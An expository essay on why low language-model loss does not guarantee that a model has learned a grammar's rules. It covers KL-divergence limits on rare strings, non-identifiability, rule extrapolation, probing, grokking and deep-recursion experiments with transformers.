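Suppose a set of valid strings has total probability $\delta$ under the grammar. If the model's loss on each string in the set is $c$ nats too high, the set adds $\delta c$ to the excess loss. Schulz and colleagues prove a more complete version for the strings that a subset of a grammar's rules can produce, and their proof works for any set of strings. The excess loss equals $\delta$ times the divergence within the set, plus $1-\delta$ times the divergence outside it, plus a term for the error in the total probability the model assigns to the set.

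A model's excess loss $K$ also limits how far, on average, it can underestimate the probabilities of the rare strings. The other strings can offset at most $\delta$ nats, so the average extra penalty on the rare ones is at most $K/\delta + 1$. For the Nested Parentheses strings with a unit deeper than 50, $\delta$ is about 0.000025, so with $K = 0.01$ the limit is about 400 nats per string. The loss therefore guarantees practically nothing about these strings, since the model could typically give them probabilities that are too low by a factor of $e^{400}$.

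Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe the problem in terms of the ratio $P(s)/Q(s)$, the factor by which the model underrates a string. The KL divergence is only the average of this ratio's logarithm, so it reveals little about the extremes. They prove that the proportion of the data that a model underrates by a factor of $N$ or more is at most

$$\frac{K}{\ln N - 1}$$

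for any $N$ above $e$. One can derive this in two steps. Write $X$ for $\ln(P(s)/Q(s))$. The average of $X - 1 + e^{-X}$ over the grammar's strings is at most $K$, because $X$ averages $K$ and $e^{-X}$ averages at most 1. This quantity is never negative, and it is at least $\ln N - 1$ whenever the model underrates a string by a factor of $N$ or more. Such strings therefore can't make up more than the stated proportion.

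With $K = 0.01$, a model could underrate up to 0.28 percent of strings by a factor of 100. The limit shrinks slowly as the factor grows, and a model could still underrate about 1 string in 1,300 by a factor of a million. Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that the KL divergence kept improving while the proportion of badly underrated answers sometimes rose. They care about these answers because a model that badly underrates the correct answer is unlikely to produce it even in many attempts.

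LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, looked for errors of this kind. They trained a GPT-2 model on English sentences and treated its output as an artificial language, so they could compute the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this language and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences. These models underestimated the probability of the fresh sentences, more severely for rarer ones, and overestimated the probability of ill-formed sentences.

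Any imperfect model must underestimate the probability of strings from the language on average, because the average log-ratio on fresh strings is the KL divergence. The larger errors on rare sentences are the informative result. The errors shrank with more training data but did not disappear.

### A model that fails beyond depth 50

A model that mimics a grammar only up to a bounded depth can have a loss only slightly above the minimum. For example, a model might be perfect on Nested Parentheses up to depth 50 but give each correct token beyond that depth only half the probability it should, which adds one bit to the loss on each of those tokens.

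A unit goes deeper than 50 with probability $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.000014. It then goes five levels further on average, just as a new unit reaches a mean depth of 5, so about ten parentheses fall in the faulty region. The excess is

$$0.000014 \times 10 \times 1 \text{ bit} \approx 0.00014 \text{ bits per unit},$$

compared with 3.6 bits of unavoidable entropy in the unit's nesting. If the same fault began at depth 20, it would cost about 0.12 bits per unit, around 3 percent of the entropy, which an ordinary test would reveal.

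| Model correct up to depth | Chance that a unit goes deeper | Excess, bits per unit | Excess relative to the unit's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 0.00014 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 0.0000000002 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000006% |

A much worse fault would still be hard to see in the loss. If the model gave each token beyond depth 50 about a millionth of the right probability, adding 20 bits to the loss on each one, the excess would be about 0.003 bits per unit. A model that handles every depth but puts the probability of nesting at 0.79 instead of 0.80 has an excess of 0.0022 bits per unit. This trivial error adds about 15 times as much to the loss as the original one-bit fault.

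Measuring 0.00014 bits is also impractical. The penalty varies by about 1.4 bits from one unit to the next because some units are deeper than others. With this much noise, one would need a sample of around 400 million units to detect the fault at two standard errors by subtracting the floor from the measured loss. For the fault at depth 20, a few thousand units are enough.

Allen-Zhu and Li compared probabilities at every position on 20,000 strings. This method removes most of the noise, but the sample must still contain a unit that goes deep enough. A sample of 20,000 Nested Parentheses strings would contain about 35,000 units, and there is a 60 percent chance that none of them would go deeper than 50.

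The validity bound implies that at least 99.98 percent of the strings this model generates are valid. But given a prompt of 60 opening parentheses and an a, the model has to write ten closing parentheses in the faulty region, each with probability 1/2, so it closes the unit correctly less than once in a thousand attempts. The success rate is so low because the prompt puts the model in a situation it would almost never reach on its own.

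Training, like the test, rarely exposes the fault. Only about 14 in a million training units go deeper than 50, so correcting the fault completely would lower the average loss by just 0.00014 bits per unit. A real model with a low loss may or may not have such a fault, which only experiments can determine.

### Excess loss as a sum over subgrammars

Schulz and colleagues study how the excess divides among the parts of a grammar. They define an inner subgrammar as the smaller grammar that starts from some nonterminal and keeps every rule that nonterminal might need. In Nested Parentheses, L1 and its two rules form an inner subgrammar, which generates everything inside a unit's outermost parentheses.

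Their main theorem says that the excess of the whole grammar is a sum,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)_{A_i} + \sum_{\alpha} \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)_{\alpha}.$$

The $A_i$ are the top-level subgrammars, those that appear directly in the start symbol's rules. The $\alpha$ are fixed strings of terminals in the same rules, such as an opening parenthesis. Each term is an average over the contexts in which that subgrammar or string can occur, weighted by the probability of each context.

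The sum arises because probabilities multiply. If a rule makes a string out of three pieces, the string's probability under the grammar is the product of the pieces' probabilities. The model's probability is also a product, taken token by token, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two is a sum with one term per piece. Each subgrammar has subgrammars of its own, so one can keep splitting the terms until no smaller subgrammars remain.

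The printed theorem has no separate term for choosing the wrong rule, but this error must be counted somewhere. It matters a great deal in Nested Parentheses, where the main source of randomness is the choice between another parenthesis and the `a`.

A simpler formula would multiply a single excess for each subgrammar by how often that subgrammar occurs. To get this formula, Schulz and colleagues must also assume that the model is "context insensitive", meaning that it gives a subgrammar's strings the same probabilities wherever the subgrammar appears. The grammar always satisfies this condition because it is context-free, but a model may not.

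Under this condition they also derive a formula for recursion. Let $R$ be the number of times that the start symbol reappears in the rule that replaces it, and let $C$ be the average excess from one use of the start symbol, leaving out whatever the reappearing copies add. Each copy brings the same total excess as the original, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = C + \mathbb{E}[R] \times \mathrm{KL}, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{C}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]}.$$

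L0 brings in 0.6 new L0s on average, so $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is 0.6. Suppose that the model makes mistakes only inside units, with an excess of $K_1$ for each. L1 appears with probability 0.7, so $C$ is $0.7K_1$, and the formula gives $0.7K_1/0.4 = 1.75K_1$. This is correct, since an average string has 1.75 units. (The formula as Schulz and colleagues print it leaves out the factor of 0.7, which would give $2.5K_1$. Their earlier corollary includes such weights.)

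The excess grows without limit as the expected recursion approaches 1. Schulz and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar in which S becomes either x, with probability $p$, or "(S and S)". The excess is then $C/(2p-1)$, which is $1.25C$ when $p$ is 0.9 and $50C$ when $p$ is 0.51. They trained small transformers on this language at different values of $p$, and the excess rose roughly in line with this formula as $p$ fell towards 0.5. The strings get longer by the same factor, so the formula is compatible with a constant excess per token and does not imply that each recursive step becomes harder to predict.

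More recursion can also make a fault visible in the loss. If the nesting rule in Nested Parentheses had probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, about 8 percent of units would go deeper than 50, and those units would have an average of 40 tokens in the faulty region. The same one-bit fault would then add about 3 bits per unit to the loss, compared with an entropy of 5.7 bits per unit. The set of valid strings would be the same, so whether the loss reveals the fault depends on the grammar's probabilities as well as its rules.

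Total loss can stay low while the loss on one subgrammar is high, as long as that subgrammar is rare, and you can't tell from the total which subgrammar is at fault. Schulz and colleagues plotted each subgrammar's contribution to the loss during training and found that their small transformers improved on all of them in parallel. They note that this doesn't follow from the theorem, and that one could construct cases where a model learns the subgrammars one after another.

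But even a separate figure for each subgrammar would not expose the depth-50 fault, because every level of nesting belongs to the same subgrammar, L1. To find the fault, one has to divide the excess by depth. Write $k_d$ for the model's average excess on the two parentheses at depth $d$, when a unit gets that far. If the model is right about everything else, the excess per unit is

$$\sum_{d \ge 1} 0.8^{\,d-1}\, k_d.$$

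With each extra level of depth, the error can therefore be 25 percent larger and have the same effect on the loss. If the total excess is 0.001 bits per unit, the error $k_d$ can be at most 0.001 bits at depth 1, 0.07 bits at depth 20, and about 56 bits at depth 50.

The faulty model also violates the condition for the simpler formulas, because it handles L1 correctly at depth 3 but not at depth 60. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own transformers, which treat a subgrammar the same way as prefixes get longer, but not when the prefixes are very deep. They call the models "context-insensitive statistically" because very deep prefixes are rare.

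### Valid output without identifying the language

So far the comparison has been with one known grammar. A related theory describes what a learner can achieve when it sees only examples and has to work out which of many languages they come from. The theory doesn't use loss, and it distinguishes producing valid strings from knowing the language.

In the 1960s, Mark Gold studied identification in the limit. An adversary secretly picks a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language but is never told whether the guess is right. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always correct.

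Gold proved that this is impossible in general, and a version of his argument works with nested parentheses. Suppose the candidates are Nested Parentheses with no depth limit and the same language with a limit of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary reveals strings of depth 1 until the learner guesses "limit 1", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The adversary then adds strings of depth 2 until the learner guesses "limit 2", and so on forever. If the adversary omits no strings along the way, it eventually reveals every string of the unlimited language, but the learner never settles on that language.

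Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed the task from identifying a language to generating strings from it. The learner must output a new string at each step, and from some point on these strings must all be valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of languages, including lists on which identification is impossible.

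*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the algorithm. At each step, the algorithm takes some of the languages that contain every string revealed so far and arranges them in a chain, each contained in the one before. It then outputs an unseen string from the smallest language in the chain that is also near enough to the start of the list. After enough steps, the chain includes the true language, and every later language in the chain is a subset of it, so the output is valid.

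Suppose the list begins with the language that allows unlimited nesting, followed by the languages with depth limits, in increasing order. The smallest suitable language soon becomes the one whose limit is the deepest nesting seen so far. The algorithm then writes new rows of units that never go deeper than its examples, so at any given moment it behaves like a bounded-depth mimic. An even simpler learner would also succeed on this list by ignoring nesting and writing longer and longer rows of (a), which are valid whatever the limit.

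Kleinberg and Mullainathan recognised that their algorithm may produce valid strings from an ever narrower part of the language, and they asked whether a learner could have both validity and breadth. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied the strictest version, in which the set of strings a model can produce must converge to all the unseen valid strings and nothing else. They proved that a large class of models, including next-token predictors, cannot meet this requirement for most collections of languages. Meeting it becomes possible for every countable collection if the learner also sees examples of invalid strings.

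Later work studied weaker requirements than complete breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, list the language's strings in a fixed order and measure how many of the first $n$ the learner eventually produces, as $n$ grows. They had shown earlier that a valid learner can always cover at least half, which is the best possible guarantee. In the new paper, the learner must cover every large region of the language well. For some collections, any learner whose output is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large regions nearly empty. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection for which no amount of invalid output improves the breadth.

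Kleinberg and Wei explain the difference by removing stretches of the counting numbers, one starting at each power of 2 and each slightly longer than the last. The gaps grow without limit, but they are so far apart that the remaining numbers still have a density of 1. Deep strings similarly have little effect on the average loss, although loss weights strings by probability, while Kleinberg and Wei count them.

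A low loss requires much more than valid output. A model that wrote only rows of (a) would have an enormous loss, because most of the grammar's strings contain deeper units, to which it would give almost no probability. To reach a low loss, a model must cover the full range of strings the grammar produces often, but the loss barely constrains how it handles strings the grammar produces rarely or never.

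The impossibility results also assume very little about how often each string appears. Kalavasis and colleagues draw examples at random but allow any distribution that covers the language. A learner that assumes fixed rule probabilities can infer more. If the nesting rule has probability 0.8 at every depth, the chance that a million units include none deeper than 50 is less than one in a million, so a learner that saw none could conclude that there was a limit. But a million units would almost certainly look the same with or without a limit at 100, because even without one, the chance that any go deeper is only about 1 in 5,000.

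## Do models with the same loss follow the same rules?

The loss doesn't constrain how a model continues a prompt that no valid string begins with, so two models could have the same loss and follow different rules. Researchers have trained many such networks, sometimes changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

### Three ways to differ at the same loss

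A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data would distinguish it from every other model. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that language models are not identifiable, and that low loss therefore can't explain their most interesting abilities. They focus on the "saturation regime", in which a model has reached the lowest possible loss on both training and test data, so loss can't rank the models that get there. They describe three kinds of non-identifiability.

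Functional non-identifiability concerns zero-probability prompts, which are beginnings that no valid string has. For example, one predictor for Nested Parentheses might count every parenthesis that is still open. Another might restart its count whenever an opening parenthesis follows something other than an opening parenthesis, because in a valid string this happens only at the start of a new unit. Both give the same probabilities on every valid string, so both have an excess loss of exactly zero and could not be distinguished by any amount of data from the grammar. But after the impossible beginning (a(a, the first writes two closing parentheses, while the second writes one and treats the unit as finished.

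Reizinger and colleagues' second kind, ε-non-identifiability, concerns prompts that are possible but very rare. Two models can differ on these prompts while their KL divergence stays below any small number ε. A bounded-depth mimic is one example. The paper's own example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Reizinger and colleagues start from a distribution that has this ability and swap the two most likely answers after long prompts of examples. The altered model always answers these prompts wrongly, but they become exponentially rarer as the number of examples grows, so the resulting increase in loss shrinks towards zero.

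Parameter non-identifiability means that two networks with different parameters can compute the same probabilities on every input. No test of their outputs can reveal the difference, although training both networks further on a new task may.

This all assumes a family of models flexible enough to include ones that have the same loss but follow different rules. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) proves that, in a suitably restricted family, two models that agree on every training context must also agree on neighbouring contexts outside the training data. Ordinary transformers have no such guarantee, so we have to find out by experiment which of the models with equal loss training produces.

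### Strings of a's followed by b's

Reizinger and colleagues tested this on a language simpler than Nested Parentheses. Each string in it is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They describe the language with two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as abaa already breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding two b's. They call this rule extrapolation.

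A five-layer transformer was trained for 50,000 passes over all 128 valid strings of up to 256 letters, then given eight-letter prompts that no valid string begins with. Over 20 seeds, the model made the counts match in 43.7 percent of cases on average, with individual runs between 34 and 63 percent.

Two more sets of models had an extra term in the loss. One set was trained on "poisoned" data, in which the completions of impossible prompts left the counts unequal. The other was trained on helpful data, in which the completions made the counts equal.

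| Training | Validation loss | Counts matched after impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With poisoned data | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With helpful data | 0.0199 | 83% |

The extra data shows only that all three behaviours are compatible with the loss, since two of the sets were trained on the behaviour in question. The 43.7 percent is more interesting because the loss did not reward it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well.

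How impressive 43.7 percent is depends on the baseline. Reizinger and colleagues give chance as zero, the score of an untrained network. But only five of the 256 possible eight-letter prompts can begin a valid string. Of the other 251, 69 already contain four a's and four b's, so a model that always ended the string immediately would score 27.5 percent without counting anything. Even the worst ordinary run scored higher than that, though not by much.

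The losses are also close but not equal. If the average includes the padding that brings every string to the same length, as seems likely from the figures, the lowest possible loss is ln(128)/257, or about 0.0189. The three sets of models are then about 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 nats per string above that minimum, in the order of the table. These differences can't explain the range from 0 to 83 percent, because the validation loss doesn't include completions of impossible prompts.

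### Other architectures and other languages

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six languages and five architectures. On the same language of a's and b's, the losses were closer to equal. Three architectures reached a loss of 0.019, which matches the floor to the reported precision: the LSTM (a recurrent network with a gated memory), its recent extension the xLSTM, and Mamba (which carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token). All three completed valid prompts perfectly. After impossible prompts, the LSTM matched the counts 38 percent of the time, the xLSTM 44 percent and Mamba 30 percent. The transformer matched them 66 percent of the time, though its loss was slightly worse at 0.022.

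Each language is again the set of strings that satisfy two rules. The prompts break one rule, and the table gives the percentage of completions that satisfy the other, averaged over five seeds. Chance is the score of a model that picks every token at random.

| Language | Rule still possible to satisfy | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | xLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with b, even number of a's | even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 59 | 68 | 45 |
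| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 7 |
| a's, then equally many b's | equal counts | 15 | 38 | 30 | 44 | 66 |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | brackets nest and pair | 13 | 54 | 64 | 69 | 98 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers, in order | equal counts | 0.3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 19 |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nesting optional | brackets pair | 13 | 100 | 68 | 77 | 98 |

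(A purely linear model, the fifth architecture, could not learn any of the languages.)

The transformer did best or came very close on four of the languages, but it failed on the two that require telling odd from even, which transformers are known to do poorly. On those two languages it also failed when given valid prompts, satisfying the even-number rule only 39 percent of the time on one and 16 percent on the other, although its loss was within 0.002 of the LSTM's. Making the transformer larger did not help.

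Two details of the method make the ranking less certain. Mészáros and colleagues report each run's highest rule accuracy and lowest loss, which may come from different points in training. They also had the models always choose the most likely next token. When they instead sampled tokens from the models' probabilities, the LSTM performed best overall. The rule a model appears to follow can therefore depend on the method used to choose its tokens.

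An average score can also hide how a model gets its answers. On the language of a's and b's, a model that kept count but never wrote an a after a b would produce equal counts whenever the prompt had no more b's than a's. That is true of 158 of the 251 prompts, or 63 percent, close to the transformer's 66 percent. Such a model would have learned to balance a's with b's, but would not treat equal counts as a separate rule.

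### What models do after an impossible token

Bau and Andreas (2021) had already found, in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, that behaviour after impossible prompts is partly predictable. They trained recurrent networks and transformers on random artificial languages, then gave them a valid beginning followed by a token that could not come next. They compared the networks' predictions with two simple hypotheses. A "local" model uses only the surprising token and predicts what usually follows it. A "global" model ignores that token and predicts from everything before it, as if some ordinary token were in its place.

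Either hypothesis alone explained a good part of the behaviour, depending on the language, but a mixture explained it best. The best mixture multiplies the two sets of probabilities, each raised to some power, so a token scores well only if it is reasonably probable under both models. In some cases this mixture predicted a network's behaviour nearly as well as a second network, trained on the same data from a different seed, did. The same held for models of English, Finnish and Mandarin, though the English models were closer to the local model and the other two to the global one.

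In Nested Parentheses, for example, no valid string begins with (a(. Given the final opening parenthesis, the local model predicts another one or an a. The global model ignores that last token and treats (a as if a closing parenthesis had followed it, so it predicts either the end of the string or the start of a new unit. The only continuation that both models allow is another opening parenthesis, so a mixture of the two would predict that. A model can therefore make this sensible prediction by combining two patterns, without any rule about impossible strings.

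### Do impossible prompts test knowledge of the language?

One can object that this doesn't show whether a model has learned the grammar. A grammar gives probabilities only for valid strings, so abaa has no correct continuation. The two "rules", equal counts and ordering, are also not in the usual grammar for this language. Both follow from its single recursive rule, which adds an a on the left and a b on the right at the same time. Even if a model had learned this rule perfectly, we would have no reason to expect it to preserve one consequence after the other had failed.

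Mészáros and colleagues concede that one can split a language into rules in several equivalent ways, and that they have no established reason to call rule extrapolation rational. They propose a reason based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a learner weighs every computable explanation of the data and gives exponentially less weight to those that need longer programs. This ideal learner would continue an impossible prompt as the simplest explanations of its training data imply. But its predictions cannot be computed, and even with unlimited data its answer depends on the initial weights. They also showed 14 people three examples and asked them to complete such prompts. The people did better than chance, but the transformer beat them on the language of a's and b's. The pilot was far too small for a firm comparison, though it suggests that people have no clear intuition about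 the right answer.

The objection seems correct, since a model may mismatch the counts after abaa despite having learned the language perfectly, or match them by using a shortcut. But two models that respond differently must be computing something different, even if their losses are identical. If "internalised the rules" means that a model's computation matches the grammar's, then a low loss cannot establish it, because different computations can produce the same loss. Some experiments use only valid strings, and the objection doesn't apply to them.

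### Same loss, different internal representations

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared the internal representations of networks with nearly equal loss. The researchers generated text from a PCFG with random rules and trained transformers to fill in a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. Most of the other models described here predict the next token instead. The entropy floor for the fill-in task was 3.196. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a network's activations which nonterminal the grammar had used at a given place in the parse tree. The test sentences came from the same grammar as the training text, so none were ungrammatical or unusual.

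Networks with nearly the same loss differed in how easily the probe could read nonterminals, which never appear in the text. One 235-million-parameter transformer was trained in the ordinary way, and a second was trained with an additional objective that worked against the probe while preserving the loss. Liu and colleagues also considered a hypothetical "look-up table" model, whose internal representation contains only the correct probabilities for each hidden token.

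| Model | Loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has a perfect loss but the worst score, so a model can predict the right probabilities without organising information about the grammar's categories the way the ordinary network did.

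Probe accuracy also varied with model size and training time. Among transformers with more than 9 million parameters, the loss hardly changed with size, but probe accuracy on one task rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped improving, by 1.6 percentage points in one network. These differences are moderate. A probe shows whether information is easy to read from a network, but not whether the network uses it.

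Liu and colleagues point to flat minima to explain these differences. Many settings of a network's parameters can have the same minimal loss. A small change to the parameters raises the loss sharply at some of these settings but barely affects it at others, which are called flat. The usual measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvature along each parameter.

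A language model's parameters keep changing after it reaches the entropy floor, because the next token in each example is still partly random and every batch moves them slightly. Liu and colleagues prove that, at the floor, the size and shape of these random movements match the curvature of the loss. The parameters jitter most in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and over many small steps they drift through equally good solutions towards flatter ones. Larger networks contain the smaller networks' solutions as special cases and also have flatter ones, which would explain why larger networks do better at the same loss.

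The measurements fit this account. On a third probing task, the adversarially trained network had more than twice the curvature of the ordinary one (19.3 against 8.0) and scored 50.2 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for the ordinary network. Curvature also fell as networks trained longer or grew larger. But this evidence is correlational. The theorem also covers only plain stochastic gradient descent with a vanishingly small step size, and the transformers were trained with a different algorithm, AdamW.

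Liu and colleagues prove for one small case that the flattest solution has the right representation. A one-layer transformer has to fill in a missing bracket in strings with equally many opening and closing brackets. It can do this perfectly with two neurons that compute the difference between the two counts, or with many random neurons whose outputs happen to combine correctly. The two-neuron solution is the flattest because the random neurons interfere with one another, which makes the loss more sensitive to each of them. The two-neuron solution also lets the network learn from a few examples to count brackets in arbitrary strings, including unbalanced ones.

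### Rules that arrive late

If training continues to change a network after its loss has levelled off, its rules might change too. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on small arithmetic tasks memorised the training examples and only much later solved new ones, a delay they called grokking. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found something similar with grammar in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* and named it structural grokking.

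In one task used by Murty and colleagues, a transformer turns English statements into questions. The hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules gave the same question for every statement in training, but they differ on a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces nonsense by moving "doesn't". Earlier researchers stopped training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off, and concluded that transformers learn the linear rule. Murty and colleagues' models also averaged less than 40 percent accuracy at that stage on sentences where the rules differ. After 300,000 training steps, the average was roughly 80 percent, and several runs were nearly perfect.

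Strictly speaking, the objection to abaa also applies to these sentences. The training distribution contains no questions formed from them, so the hierarchical answer is correct only by the rules of English. But Murty and colleagues also used a language of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. They grouped strings by shape, meaning the sequence of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, and tested on shapes that happened to be missing from the training set. All of these strings are valid, and the grammar determines which type of bracket must close each one. Here too, accuracy on the unseen shapes kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. A model can therefore seem fully trained by the usual measure while it is still getting better at valid but unfamiliar strings. The test strings were nested no deeper than the training strings,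 so the result doesn't show what happens at greater depths.

Network depth also mattered. On the two English tasks, models with an intermediate number of layers learned the hierarchical rule most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. Murty and colleagues measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled a tree, and networks at the best-performing depth scored highest. But the trees that best matched the computation were close to the correct ones in all the models, including those that failed to generalise.

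Later work has confirmed that models can learn the hierarchical rule, but suggests that long training doesn't reliably produce it. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained the same kind of model from 50 seeds on each of several datasets. All the runs had about the same training loss and perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. On unfamiliar sentences, every run that stabilized scored either 100 percent or 0, depending on which rule it had learned. The other runs' scores fluctuated throughout training. An average of 80 percent can therefore come from a group in which few models score close to 80.

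The outcome depended largely on the training data. The training set also contained statements that the model only had to copy, some of which had a clause between the subject and its verb. When Qin and colleagues removed the statements with such a clause, all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule for questions. The outcome also depended on how many different sentence structures the copied statements had. With fewer than 5, models memorised how to treat each structure. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that the delay occurs when parts of the data favour competing rules, and that without such competition a model learns one rule straight away.

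Two papers from 2026 question other claims about grokking. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* studied transformers that combine two facts through an intermediate one, and found that they follow the same internal steps before and after grokking. In the late phase, the models gradually apply an existing procedure to more facts, which does not fit the view that a model suddenly acquires a rule. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports three findings from single runs of a network with 12,000 parameters, including one that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking. None of the three held up over ten or more random seeds. Any claim about which rule a type of model learns needs a comparable number of runs.

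### Two rules in one network

The runs that swing back and forth suggest that one network can contain both rules. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2025), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues looked for both rules directly. They took a transformer partway through training on the question task, when it was 100 percent correct on familiar sentences and 30 percent correct on the new kind. They switched off some of its attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens, without changing any other parameter.

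Keeping one set of heads produced a smaller network that scored 100 percent on the new sentences. Keeping a different set produced one that scored 100 percent on familiar sentences and 0 percent on new ones, as the linear rule would. The method uses a small sample of the new sentences to choose the heads, so it might have created these abilities instead of finding them. To check, Ahuja and colleagues applied it to untrained networks, which stayed at chance. Both subnetworks persisted to the end of training, even when the full model had come to follow the hierarchical rule. The linear one disappeared only when the training data included examples that contradicted the linear rule. Networks with one head per layer generalised fairly well, but the method found neither subnetwork in them, and it is unclear how they worked.

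If this result holds more widely, the question of which rule a network has learned may have no single answer. The loss can't be used to answer it, since both subnetworks were perfect on the kind of data used to calculate the loss.

Ahuja and colleagues also asked why models tend to learn the hierarchical rule. They found that models learned it reliably only when trained to predict every token in the text. Models trained on four other objectives, such as predicting only the question or only its first verb, often failed to learn it. On the question task, models that predicted every token averaged 76 percent accuracy, close to the earlier result of Murty and colleagues.

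Their explanation is Bayesian. They score a grammar by how well it fits the data and how simple it is, and they count a grammar with fewer and shorter rules as simpler. They wrote four grammars for a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject, and scored them on 120 sentence types that are consistent with both rules. The scores are logarithms, so values closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
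|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (context-free) | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear (regular) | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| Any word category may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |

Fit is the negative of the total loss, so the highest fit is the lowest loss. The memorised list ranks first, with −574, or −120 × ln 120, which is the best possible score for 120 equally likely types. The linear grammar ranks second. The hierarchical grammar ranks third, partly because it also gives probability to 60 sentence types that are not in the data. It has the best total only because it is much simpler than the other two. Transformers trained on these sentences followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly on new sentences.

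With only 12 sentence types, the most permissive grammar had the best total, and transformers trained on them showed no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules. The account therefore got both cases right, but there are only two. The margin also depends on how well the grammars are written. When Ahuja and colleagues used a search procedure to simplify them, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the larger dataset fell from 229 to 67. They say that they have found a correlation with an ideal learner and have not shown that transformers contain such a grammar or weigh simplicity in this way.

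The simplest rule that fits the training data can also be the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that solve a problem by calling themselves on smaller parts of it with models that write out all their reasoning in one continuous text. Given enough data, the two do equally well on familiar problems but differ on unfamiliar ones. For the second kind of model, access to the whole text can make generalisation worse, because a wrong rule may then be simpler to describe than the intended one.

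## What happens on valid strings too unlikely to appear in training?

The grammar determines the correct probabilities for every valid string, including strings too unlikely to appear in any realistic training set. A wrong prediction on such a string is therefore a real mistake, whereas an invalid prompt like abaa has no right answer. Nested Parentheses has an unlimited number of these rare strings, because each extra level of nesting makes a string less likely but keeps it valid.

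### Shallow rows and deep nesting

Schulz and colleagues built a test on this idea in a paper they released in October 2025 and revised in June 2026. They trained a small transformer on Nested Parentheses until its loss was very low. The model is a scaled-down version of nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact reimplementation of GPT-2. The configuration that fits this grammar has two layers, two attention heads, and a vocabulary of five tokens: the three terminals plus markers for the beginning and end of a string. It represents each token with 20 numbers and reads at most 256 tokens at a time.

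They then lengthened the context either by adding shallow units, as in (a)(a)(a), which didn't deepen the nesting, or by adding only opening parentheses, which deepened it by one level per token. After each context, they compared the transformer's next-token probabilities with the grammar's.

The error stayed low throughout with shallow units, but with opening parentheses it rose as the nesting deepened. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the transformer appears to master the rules at shallow depth but does not handle deeper recursion robustly. They do not settle on a cause. They also mention a similar contrast in GPT-5.1's arithmetic, but call this observation purely anecdotal.

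They also put a short prefix in front of the opening parentheses, to find out whether the earlier part of the string mattered. One prefix was a row of six shallow units and another was a single deeply nested unit. The last was invalid: (a)(a)(a))(aa)(a)(a), which closes one parenthesis too many and puts two a's side by side. The three error curves were nearly identical and reached about 0.16 to 0.17 at depth 200. (The October version had said that a deeply nested valid prefix could do more harm than an ungrammatical one, so that difference was apparently not a stable finding.)

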